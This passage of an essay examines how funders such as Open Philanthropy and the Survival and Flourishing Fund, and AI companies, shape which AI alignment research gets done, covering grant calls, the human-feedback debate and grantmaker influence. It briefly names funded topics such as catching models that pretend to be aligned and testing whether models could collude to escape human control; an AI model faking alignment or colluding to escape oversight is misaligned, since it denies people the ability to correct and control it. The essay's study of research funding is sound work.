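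The ties are well documented, but the public record doesn't show that Open Philanthropy made, refused or altered any grant because of them. The critics' suspicion is reasonable, but the funder's 2017 reasons could also explain the pattern. Someone who sincerely believed that a few companies would decide how AI turned out would also befriend their staff, advise them and go to work for them.

### How the companies shape research

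By the time Karnofsky joined Anthropic, the companies no longer needed a philanthropist's help to influence alignment research. They decide which safety researchers to hire, what those researchers work on, and which outsiders may study their strongest models.

*What just happened?* gives Ngo's account of how this worked inside OpenAI, where he was a researcher from 2021. Amodei led the effort to scale up from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and justified it largely by arguing that alignment research needed stronger models. The journalist Karen Hao records him saying in 2019 that he wanted a model good enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the scaling internally, while Geoffrey Irving supported it. On this account, Amodei and Christiano, Open Philanthropy's two advisers at OpenAI, disagreed about one of the most important research decisions of the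 decade, even though they had shared a house, an employer and a funder.

WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the internet, is another of Ngo's examples. He remembers John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, presenting it in 2021 as alignment work because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment chose to join the project, which their employer had described in those terms. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a member of the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

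Irving then moved to DeepMind, where, according to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, his arrival tipped the company towards large language models. In 2020 he started work on Gopher, its first such model, and he later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. He has since written that safety work inside companies both improves safety and speeds up AI progress, and that this made him uneasy. Researchers often carry an agenda from one employer to the next, as Irving did. He left for Britain's AI Security Institute, and this year Coefficient Giving, the main funder, backed his new organisation, Resolution, with its largest AI safety grant.

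Anthropic's first paper described a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". The researchers wanted to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and wrote that earlier researchers had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because they had no highly capable general systems to study. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing the assistant to have something to align. Both descriptions fit the facts. It matters who owns the models because an agenda built on studying the strongest systems is open mainly to people who have them.

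The companies also fund outside researchers. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman systems. It chose the topics in advance, including interpretability and ways for weak supervisors to oversee stronger models. Its own Superalignment team, which it had promised a fifth of its computing power, had the same interests. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after its two leaders resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, joined Anthropic. In February 2026 OpenAI announced another $7.5 million for independent alignment research.

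Anthropic's fellows programme gives people from outside the company a stipend, computing power and several months with a staff mentor. Mentors propose the projects, so newcomers learn which questions Anthropic thinks are worth asking before they have settled on their own. When it launched the programme, Anthropic said that fellows would mainly use open models and publicly available services rather than its private models.

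That restriction affects whole areas of research. Anyone can send questions to a commercial model and study the answers, but tracing what happens inside the network requires its internal numbers, which the leading American companies keep secret for their best systems. Outsiders therefore do much of their interpretability work on smaller or older models. The companies have good reasons to guard the numbers, since thieves and rivals could use them, but the secrecy still limits outside research.

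These jobs, grants and rules give the companies an influence over the research agenda that Coefficient Giving can't match, because it has no frontier model to offer. The companies' influence is easier to document than that of the personal ties, because companies state their preferences when they name topics. It is harder to say what the researchers would have done otherwise, since many of the fellows and grantees probably wanted to work on these subjects already.

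### Did human feedback serve safety or products?

The fiercest dispute over company research concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind InstructGPT. Christiano, Irving and Leike saw it as a first step towards methods that would let people supervise systems smarter than themselves. Ngo says the next step more or less never came. He sees little difference between the work in their papers and what a far-sighted engineer would have done if interested only in making models more capable.

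Christiano defended the research in an essay published in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT became very popular. He claimed, in a passage Ngo quotes, that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it "via supervised learning on good dialogs", which means training the model to imitate examples of good conversations, with no reward based on human preferences. If Christiano is right, the alignment researchers who developed training on human feedback did not cause the boom in AI investment, because a simpler method was available.

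Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, disputed this in a reply. He thought human feedback had mattered a good deal to ChatGPT's success, and so to the investment and competition it set off. Ngo finds Habryka's reasons convincing and adds evidence of his own.

Ngo first cites people's preference for the small InstructGPT model over one more than 100 times larger. He takes the larger model to have already had supervised training, which would make this a direct test of Christiano's claim. But the headline comparison in OpenAI's paper was with plain GPT-3, which had been trained on neither written examples nor human preferences, so the result can't separate the effects of the two. Beth Barnes, another researcher, also told Ngo that the model had probably learned the tastes of the particular people judging it.

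Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said of Sparrow that the raw networks "were not that compelling to talk to" and that a real chatbot needed human feedback. This evidence has the same weakness, because Hassabis was comparing human feedback with no further training at all. The third case is closer to what Ngo needs. According to Ngo, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, was not trained on human feedback, and in early 2023 it produced some fairly unhinged conversations. That suggests human feedback made chatbots easier to sell. But a single product, built in a hurry by another company, can't show how well OpenAI would have done with supervised training alone.

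Christiano had a second argument, which would hold even if human feedback did speed up AI progress. If researchers had avoided it, existing models would have seemed less capable than they were, and companies would have invested less. Once people discovered the hidden ability, they would have spent heavily and caught up very quickly. Alignment researchers call such unused potential an "overhang", and fear that a sudden jump would leave no time to learn from mistakes. Christiano also preferred that training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a developer already spending $10 billion has less room to scale up suddenly.

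Ngo replies that doing something earlier usually lets people do more later. Christiano himself had argued that AI progress would feed on itself, which makes an early push more dangerous. An overhang argument also works only if some other input stays scarce enough to limit progress. Ngo lists safety-minded people who have found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment, public awareness and even the immigration of AI researchers. If they all succeed, no scarce input remains. This is his most persuasive objection because it does not depend on how much human feedback contributed to ChatGPT. However, such arguments could still be correct even though, as he shows, they are easy to abuse.

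The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied to Ngo that restricting which questions researchers may ask is contrary to real scientific progress. Ngo does praise the early interpretability research by Olah's team at Anthropic.

Human feedback served both aims, so companies had a reason to hire for it that they never had for logical induction. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 while advising Open Philanthropy, so the main funder was hearing about the value of such work from one of the people who did it. No published evidence shows that this advice moved money towards human feedback, and the funder had little need to pay for that research because OpenAI was already doing so.

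### Christiano and the OpenAI Foundation

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board. The foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, which is now a public benefit corporation and must pursue a stated public aim as well as profit. Christiano will also be a non-voting observer on the company's board and sit on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

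Karnofsky's seat in 2017 gave him nothing like this formal power. Some constraints also come from outside the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained. One requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. The attorneys general also meet the nonprofit's board twice a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. It is unknown whether the committee would stop a profitable release. Readers of Christiano's announcement doubted that a company would follow its own rules if it could ignore them.

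In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the next year and a 15% risk in the next three years. He wrote that no company, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. Asked about his departure in 2021, he confirmed he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which forbade criticism of the company. He said he owns no OpenAI shares and owned none when he entered government.

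Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy when he signed the exit agreement, which included a promise not to criticise OpenAI in public. That promise would not necessarily have affected what he told the funder in private, and nobody has produced evidence that it did. But other researchers followed his public writing closely, and he did not tell them about the promise until 2026. OpenAI told former employees in 2024 that it would not enforce the clause.

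He remains an adviser at the US government's AI standards centre but will recuse himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This arrangement is stricter than the one Open Philanthropy described in 2017. It also means the government loses his help with testing models, which was a large part of his work there.

Alignment researchers were divided. One critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, left an online workspace that many Bay Area safety researchers share. The critic argued that Christiano's views had shaped the group's strategy more than anyone else's and that his new position would keep him from speaking frankly about AI companies. Another commenter thought it sensible for some people to give up speaking publicly to reason with powerful institutions, as long as others stayed independent.

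The foundation will also fund research. Its programme on "AI resilience" includes support for independent testing of models, stronger industry standards and basic safety research, according to Claw Times (2026). It has also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving, as a commenter on *$1 billion is not enough* pointed out, although he had specialised in health research. Christiano's announced duties concern safety oversight, so he may have little say over these grants.

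Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* whether the OpenAI Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Altman sits on the foundation's board, and most of the board's members are also directors of the company. Most of the foundation's wealth is a 26% stake in OpenAI, so the amount it can spend on safety research depends on the value of a company whose models that research may show to be unsafe.

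## How does a funder's preference become a field's research agenda?

Unlike an AI company, which can tell its staff what to work on, a philanthropist can only decide what to pay for. Open Philanthropy's staff have also said they think it normal for grantees to disagree with them. But the funder's preferences can still affect a researcher who has never spoken to anyone there, because its staff and advisers screen applications, write the funding calls, decide which organisations are worth starting and pay for the courses that newcomers take.

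### An adviser on someone else's panel

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute invited proposals, planned to spend about $6 million in the first round, and received nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy, then still a joint project with GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because it thought the institute would otherwise have to turn down good projects (GiveWell, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). The institute funded 37 projects.

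Open Philanthropy also wanted a say in the choice. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says that a major reason for considering the grant was the hope that the institute would let a potential funder take part in the process more than it otherwise would. It did, and Amodei joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round, and 10 of them did. Open Philanthropy's impression, though it was not certain, was that none of the 10 would have advanced without him. The panel funded four of them and rejected four. The other two failed or dropped out at some point that Open Philanthropy's notes do not record.

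Open Philanthropy's money also affected which projects were funded. About eight of the 37 were below the cut-off when it decided to contribute, though it later thought the institute might have funded some of them by trimming other grants. If none of those eight were among Amodei's four, Open Philanthropy may have been decisive for 12 projects, about a third of the round, while supplying about a sixth of the money.

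Open Philanthropy did not use this influence to turn the round towards deep learning. GiveWell thought deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. This may have been because the organisers had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals. The winners included a MIRI project led by Fallenstein and one led by Christiano on how machines might learn human values. Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to MIRI in 2015. MIRI's former executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, was a GiveWell analyst, and Soares shared a house with two other analysts.

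Two years later Open Philanthropy was more worried about projects that were nominally about safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. Choosing among applications can't prevent this, because applicants have already chosen their subjects and only need to describe them as safety research.

### Calls that name the topics

From 2021 Open Philanthropy wrote its own calls for proposals, which gave it a say before anyone applied.

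| Call | What it asked for | Money | What it excluded or discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Alignment projects on deep learning, in four directions | $16.6 million granted | Work unconnected to deep learning |
| November 2023 | Benchmarks for AI agents | $25 million granted | Tests of alignment, values or refusal of harmful requests |
| Early 2025 | 21 areas of technical safety | About $40 million planned | High bar for conceptual work, new model designs and entirely new agendas |

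Nick Beckstead, who had led the MIRI review, wrote the 2021 call with his colleague Asya Bergal. It focused on scenarios in which developers build advanced AI out of large neural networks. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years to measure risks, improve training on human feedback, work out what happens inside networks (interpretability), or make models truthful. They also had to explain how success would make it less likely that AI systems seize power from people. Christiano's prosaic assumption had become a condition for this funding, so a mathematician working on logical uncertainty could apply only with a project on neural networks.

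Few people chose the four directions. Before the launch, Open Philanthropy asked readers of a specialist forum to comment on a draft, but *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy's AI alignment RFP* warned that Open Philanthropy was unlikely to add or remove directions at that stage. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021), the version that Bergal posted on LessWrong, names five people who wrote the topics: Beckstead; Bergal; Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy; Owain Evans, whom the Future of Life Institute had funded in 2015; and Jacob Steinhardt, one of the four advisers who had judged MIRI's papers. The grants came to $16.6 million in April 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), and many went to researchers at universities such as Stanford, Princeton and Toronto.

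The 2023 call was narrower. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) described a disagreement among experts. Some expected AI to outperform professionals at almost everything within decades, while others thought language models would have a modest impact before hitting fundamental limits. Open Philanthropy hoped that better benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems, would bring the two groups closer to agreement. It wanted benchmarks for agents, meaning language models that can use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks over many steps. The tasks had to resemble real work, and the hardest had to be such that an agent able to do them would have huge economic effects or pose serious dangers.

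Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks of how competent agents were when they didn't refuse harmful requests. It excluded proposals to measure whether agents would refuse, or whether models were aligned. It acknowledged that the benchmarks it wanted might speed up dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits were greater. It closed the call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants.

*Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, a forum post, objected that at least two of the grants went to professors who were developing agents. One was $1,045,620 to Princeton for a software engineering benchmark. The funder had accepted in its call that some projects would improve agents incidentally, and people who build agents may be the best judges of what agents can't yet do. But the objection shows how money from a call for a product close to mainstream research tends to go to mainstream researchers.

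The call cited work by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, as an example of the research it was meant to fund. It also disclosed that METR had begun inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center and that Christiano was married to Cotra, who led the call.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was the broadest call, listing 21 research areas chosen in consultation with its technical advisers. It marked eight as favourites, including attempts to catch models that pretend to be aligned and tests of whether models could collude to escape human control. It set a high bar for three others, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and "new moonshots", meaning entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy admitted that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not a ranking of what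 mattered most. It also expected to fund some work outside the list.

The high bar fits poorly with Open Philanthropy's reasons for the call. It wrote that many current safety techniques would probably break down once AI became capable enough, and that fixing this seemed to require fundamental research towards a more principled theory. MIRI had been saying something similar for years. The call did ask for theory, such as the study of why trained networks generalise well or badly, but it was theory of neural networks. The admission about evaluators may explain the high bar for everything else. A grantmaker can judge an experiment on a familiar subject fairly quickly, but judging an entirely new agenda may take as long as the 100 hours Dewey spent on MIRI's, and may still be inconclusive.

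Researchers who replied to the forum version of the call, *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, disagreed about what was missing. One was sad to find so little about alignment itself, in the sense of building a system that does what its developer intended. He considered only one area directly relevant, the search for alternatives to training models on attacks, and didn't expect much from the moonshots. Another thought philanthropists should prefer something closer to moonshots, because companies would adopt ordinary alignment techniques without prompting if the techniques made models more useful, and would ignore them otherwise.

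The forum version links to hundreds of papers and offers about a hundred sample projects, so it also serves as a reading list for people who never apply.

### A year's grants, sorted by topic

A single call for proposals can account for much of a year's grants. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a forum post from October 2024, classified by subject the grants that Open Philanthropy had listed under risks from advanced AI, excluding those for policy. Technical safety grants in 2024 came to $28 million, of which 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. Most of the evaluation and benchmark grants came from the 2023 call.

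Excluding evaluations, the author counted $62.1 million in funding in 2022, $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million for all of 2024, which would be a fall of 83% in two years.

These numbers are rough. The author spent only a few hours on them, usually classified a grant by its name alone, and said there were definitely errors. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff broadly accepted the picture but replied that the website did not yet show every grant approved in 2024, so that year's figure was too low to compare with earlier years. Another reader noted that Open Philanthropy paid for much of its training and recruitment through a separate programme, which the author's filter missed. Open Philanthropy later reported a 2024 total of $168 million, six times the author's figure, though this also covers security and field-building. The $19 million for evaluations is 11% of that total.

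The 2021 call may also have inflated the 2022 total from which funding fell. Its $16.6 million came that year and could account for about a quarter of the $62.1 million. The fall therefore happened partly because no similar call followed.

Staffing probably explains some of the rest. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with a critic that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical work. But he said that when his team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to fund. During that shortage, the interests of the few people making grants mattered even more than usual, and Cotra's call produced most of the year's evaluation money.

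The analysis also raises the concern that evaluations would tell people when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them. The staff member answered that clear evidence of what models can do makes people willing to pay for safeguards. The emphasis on evaluations was reasonable if governments and companies act on the results. Otherwise, Open Philanthropy will have spent a year of its limited grantmaking on warnings that they ignored.

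### Does targeted money change what scientists study?

The economist Kyle Myers studied this question in medicine in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). He used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists respond when the agency offers money for particular topics. It took a substantial amount of money to move scientists even slightly away from their usual subjects. Myers also found that targeted money attracted more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the extra cost.

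In 2017, Open Philanthropy noticed that many of the Future of Life Institute's grants averaged around $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost. An established professor is unlikely to abandon a research programme for that amount, and would find it easier to describe existing work as safety research.

The comparison is limited because the scientists Myers studied had laboratories, reputations and a large agency that also funded topics they chose themselves. An alignment researcher whom the main funder turns down has fewer alternatives, so that funder's calls for proposals should have more influence. Many alignment researchers are also young and have no established subject to leave. If Myers's result carries over, targeted money would do little to turn agent foundations theorists into experimenters. It would attract machine-learning researchers already working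 on related problems, and would matter most to people choosing their first topic.

### Finding a gap and a founder

Muehlhauser, who now leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, described another approach in 2026. His team had always funded incoming proposals and renewed past grants. Because it expected less time before transformative AI, it was putting more effort into "active grantmaking", in which staff identify something the field lacks, recruit a strong founder to supply it, and help the new project grow quickly. His examples included a credible scorecard for AI companies, better ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, and additional specialised auditors. He said there were dozens of such projects to start.

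Active grantmaking gives a funder more control than an open call does, because the funder's staff decide what the project is before they know who will run it, while applicants to a call write their own proposals. Muehlhauser's team closed one of its open calls to make room for active grantmaking, although it would have preferred to have enough staff for both. It made the change because good applications for many of the gaps never came. A funder that waits for proposals will fund whatever researchers already want to do, which may leave out dull but necessary work.

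Few people decide which research gets funded. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, between 10 and 33 people could distribute the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to give to AI work in 2026. He wrote that generalist grantmakers often come straight from university, and that four such recruits had moved a great deal of money and contributed to strategy within 18 months. Since a grant usually needs only one approver besides its investigator, two people can decide a research group's future.

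Funders can also act quickly. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation. The institute will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, so the funder's current interests extend beyond experiments. Through a separate scheme, Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving is looking for founders of ambitious new safety organisations. It thinks many suitable people now work at the leading AI companies, where they will already have formed views about which safety problems matter.

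Muehlhauser said that when his organisation hires one grantmaker fewer, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted this. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also said that his fund's temporary evaluators choose such groups within a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that well-run groups may have funding gaps because they are trying to find other funders, because their next project falls short of his organisation's standard, or because they are waiting in its queue. He added that reacting to applications takes far less time than working out what is missing. By his account, then, money goes unspent partly because the funder wants to shape the field and lacks the staff to do it.

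### Courses, mentors and the next generation

Many researchers come to the field through a course or a mentoring programme, and Coefficient Giving funds several of the main ones. It has also paid for scholarships and for professionals to switch into safety work. Coefficient Giving says that BlueDot Impact's courses have trained more than 4,500 people. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* reports that MATS trains more than 100 aspiring researchers a year, which is more than Arb Research's highest estimate of the total number of full-time alignment theorists, 73.

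In programmes like MATS, the mentor largely determines the subject, because a newcomer who has only a few months usually works on something the mentor knows how to supervise. Open Philanthropy credited graduates of MATS and three similar programmes with contributions to interpretability, evaluations and the problem of losing control of AI, but didn't mention agent foundations. A funder can encourage experimental work without choosing the mentors, because paying for more places when most potential mentors do experiments will mostly produce experimenters. Short programmes may also favour projects that give a result in a few months, which theory often can't.

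Coefficient Giving's technical safety team runs a mentoring stream at MATS that teaches fellows grantmaking. The fellows help investigate applications and propose gaps that a new organisation might fill. Under a mentor's guidance, they may also write a section of a future call after reviewing the literature and consulting outside experts. A trainee may therefore draft the description of a subject that hundreds of people will read before deciding what to work on. If the funder trains its grantmakers in the areas its staff already know, and its calls favour areas its grantmakers know, the bias acknowledged in the 2025 call could sustain itself. Outside experts are the main check on this, provided they don't all come from the same areas.

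The jobs available after training also affect what people research. One critic complained that community-building programmes were bringing hundreds of people into AI safety while philanthropists offered little money for their work afterwards. Trainees in that position will look at who is hiring, which is often an AI company, and the company then chooses the research done by people the funder paid to train.

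In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction have merged into one community, whose efforts to recruit people and produce knowledge reinforce each other. They examine how this happens in online forums and career advice, the forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

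Newcomers learn what the field considers important partly through activities that cost very little, so counting grants misses some of that learning. But Ahmed and colleagues' study can't separate the funder's effect from that of friends, forums and admired researchers. It also treats the field as one community, so it better explains how people come to share assumptions than why one research agenda grew faster than another. MIRI's supporters and Christiano's used the same forums, for example, so forum use alone doesn't explain the difference in growth.

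### When grantees need a second funder

Many grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source, so the main funder can't make them grow unless other donors like the work too. Coefficient Giving has sometimes encouraged grantees to find other donors by offering to match those donors' gifts.

Established groups benefit most from this arrangement. A new organisation started by the funder, or an individual researcher asking for a year's salary, may have no second donor. Where there is a second donor who takes advice from the first, both halves of the budget may reflect the same opinion.

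### Good Ventures leaves some areas

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller areas and, by default, would not enter new ones in the near term. It didn't publish a list of the areas it was leaving, but said they made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one programme. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision.

The reason was mostly limited attention. Good Ventures said that working on so many subjects had stretched it too thin, because each new one took time and energy from its leaders. In *An update from Good Ventures*, a long forum discussion from that June, Moskovitz explained that he had long deferred to others' judgement as the list of causes grew. He gave the example of insect welfare, which took little money but required him to defend choosing it over chickens, cows or pigs, and he wasn't convinced.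 He preferred that someone who felt strongly about it take over.

Every subject brings this kind of burden however small the grant, so it counts most heavily against small and unusual subjects. Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, said in the same discussion that his staff would now need a stronger case before recommending any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention. He added that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

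Participants worked out for themselves which areas Good Ventures had left. One named the welfare of wild animals, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, the possible moral status of digital minds, and gene editing. No published list includes agent foundations. One critic, who said he didn't know all the areas, mentioned MIRI and decision theory among the unusual subjects that he thought had attracted other large donors to the field, but that isn't evidence that Good Ventures had just left them. Open Philanthropy's last research grant to MIRI dated from 2020, and MIRI decided to part with its agent foundations team in 2024. Moskovitz wrote that Good Ventures would still fund "a lot of weird things", and that AI safety deserved more of its attention than before.

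The research group Rethink Priorities said that Good Ventures' decision ended funding that had sustained much of its output on farmed invertebrates and wild animals for 18 months. Another donor promised to fund its insect work through 2026, but the rest of its work on these animals had no secure funding.

Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding everything his organisation did except LessWrong. This included Lightspeed Grants, a project meant to give other donors a way to distribute money. He said staff had also discouraged him from such work for years, mostly in casual conversation, and then turned it down without asking what it would cost. Another commenter thought the refusal reasonable because Tallinn was already willing to fund the project. Habryka answered that he had asked for running costs, not money to give away. Moskovitz said he was sorry that Open Philanthropy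 might have dissuaded Habryka, since they both wanted more independent funders, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

Good Ventures partly reversed the decision. In October 2025, Berger reported that it was again open to funding work on digital minds, and would consider more conservative groups in AI policy and some research on the long-term future. Even an interruption of just over a year may have lasting effects, because a small group can dissolve in that time.

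### What researchers keep to themselves

A funder may also influence people who never apply, if they avoid subjects or opinions they expect it to dislike. The strongest evidence for this in the 2024 discussion came from the donor himself, Moskovitz. He told Habryka that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", which he hadn't intended and would try to reduce. But he said he was relying on Habryka's sense of how people felt, which he trusted more than his own, and he had no separate knowledge of the effect.

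Habryka later said his best guess was that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could hurt an applicant's chances of getting money through Open Philanthropy, and that criticizing Open Philanthropy itself mattered much less. He gave no example of a critic who had been rejected.

Muehlhauser disputed much of this picture in late 2024. He said his organisation had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI poses catastrophic risks. He also said that several grantees regularly criticised the leading AI companies, that he wished more would, and that most of the guesses he had heard about why his organisation had rejected someone were wrong. A colleague later collected examples of staff and grantees criticising AI companies, though a reader questioned whether one person listed was a grantee.

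Both accounts can be true. Some grantees do speak out, but they are presumably the ones who worry least about the consequences, so their example doesn't show that criticism carries no risk. If most guesses about rejections are wrong, applicants may also be avoiding work that the funder would gladly have supported. Open Philanthropy rejects most applications, and Good Ventures didn't publish the areas it had stopped funding, so people had a lot to guess about.

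This is hard to settle from outside, as the dispute over conservative groups shows. Muehlhauser said that Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some of them changed little in practice, because other donors had millions of dollars available and his team had found only a few good conservative projects in years of looking. Habryka thought the team didn't meet most of the people who could do such work. Muehlhauser would have seen the same shortage of good projects if founders had decided there was no point in applying. Favaloro was surprised at how few excellent technical projects were ready to fund, and that shortage could also have either explanation.

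## Have other funders backed different research?

A researcher who expects Coefficient Giving to turn down an idea can take it to about a dozen other funders. Together, they have supported a wider range of policy work, subjects and unknown individuals than Coefficient Giving has. They have added much less support for agent foundations, partly because many of them rely on the same few donors and advisers.

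### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, using a method called the S-process. It hires temporary evaluators, called recommenders, who each estimate how much good each applicant would do with every extra dollar. That amount usually falls as an applicant receives more money, because the most useful spending comes first. The donor decides how much to trust each recommender, and software combines their estimates.

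Suppose a donor trusts two evaluators, Ann and Ben, equally and lets each allocate $300,000 among three applicants. The table shows the value per dollar that each evaluator expects from an applicant's first, second and third $100,000. Each evaluator uses their own scale, so only numbers in the same column can be compared.

| Applicant | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10, 7, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
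| Experimental lab | 8, 5, 3 | 9, 6, 4 |
| Training course | 4, 2, 1 | 5, 3, 1 |

Each evaluator starts with the highest number and works down until the money runs out. If both want to pay for the same $100,000, they split it.

Ann pays for the theory group's first two instalments of $100,000 and half of each of the lab's first two, which uses up her $300,000. Ben pays the other half of the lab's first two instalments, then the course's first $100,000 and all of the lab's third instalment. The theory group gets $200,000, the lab $300,000 and the course $100,000.

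Under this method, unusual work gets funded only while someone with money to allocate believes in it. Ben thinks the theory is worthless, but he can't stop Ann from funding it. The theory group would have received nothing if a committee had needed both of them to agree, or if the donor had given Ben the whole $600,000, since he would have split it equally between the lab and the course. If Ann leaves and her $300,000 goes with her, the theory group loses all its funding, the lab loses $100,000 and the course loses nothing.

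The evaluators also have very little time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz described his fourth time as a recommender for the fund, in 2026. The fund expected about 30 hours of work from each recommender, and over 200 applications remained after an initial filter, which left about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more in a round, and still felt short of time. Daniel Dewey, by comparison, had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda alone. Recommenders who already understand agent foundations can fund it quickly, but the others don't have time to learn it during the round.

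### Do different evaluators choose more theory?

Some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders know agent foundations well. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who run MIRI, among the six recommenders on the main track. Two smaller tracks, on fairness and freedom, had six more recommenders.

By then, MIRI's leaders had lost hope in agent foundations, MIRI's old kind of mathematics, and turned to campaigning for a halt to advanced AI. Their presence on this panel is therefore little reason to expect it to support that research. They bring a view that is rare among Coefficient Giving's staff, but it is mainly a view about policy.

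Tallinn's own priorities fit this pattern. He wants to support ways of restricting AI, including speed limits, off-switches, liability laws and certification of data centres, as well as constructive uses such as healthcare tools. Someone lobbying for a speed limit on AI has a much better chance of funding from Tallinn than from a donor who avoids controversial politics, but this difference helps a mathematician less.

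The fund's recommenders have considered theoretical work. Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), a guide for donors based largely on applications to the fund, has a separate category for mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals had no such category.

In 2021 an anonymous supporter gave MIRI cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million, slightly more than all of Open Philanthropy's research grants to it, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the Ethereum blockchain, gave over $4 million. These gifts arrived after MIRI had reported that its private research programme had failed. So a lack of money from Open Philanthropy didn't stop MIRI from working on agent foundations, although more money in 2016 might have made a difference.

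### Small grants to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 and makes small grants, often a few months' salary for one person. In its *April 2019* (2019) round, it gave $875,150 to 21 recipients. Fund managers voted independently, then discussed the results until they agreed. MIRI received $50,000, and Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, received $30,000. Turner's thesis drew on agent foundations to study agents that pursue their goals mildly. The two grants made up about 9% of the money.

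The fund grew quickly after that. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each, and accepted 37% of applications. Grants of this size suit theory better than most experimental work, because some theorists need only a salary, while a group that wants to train large models needs far more. But such small grants rarely last long enough for a problem that may take ten years.

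Regranting is another way to reach individuals. Manifund has run an AI safety regranting programme each year since 2023, giving people with good contacts their own budgets and letting each decide alone what to fund. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because everybody knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed.

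In one case, other funders kept up a line of research that Good Ventures had temporarily left. In October 2023 Joel Becker, a regrantor, gave the philosopher Rob Long $7,200 so that he could spend five weeks studying whether AI systems might be conscious instead of applying for jobs. Long went on to found Eleos AI, which tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for signs that its welfare might matter. Macroscopic, Longview and others gave Eleos more than $2 million.

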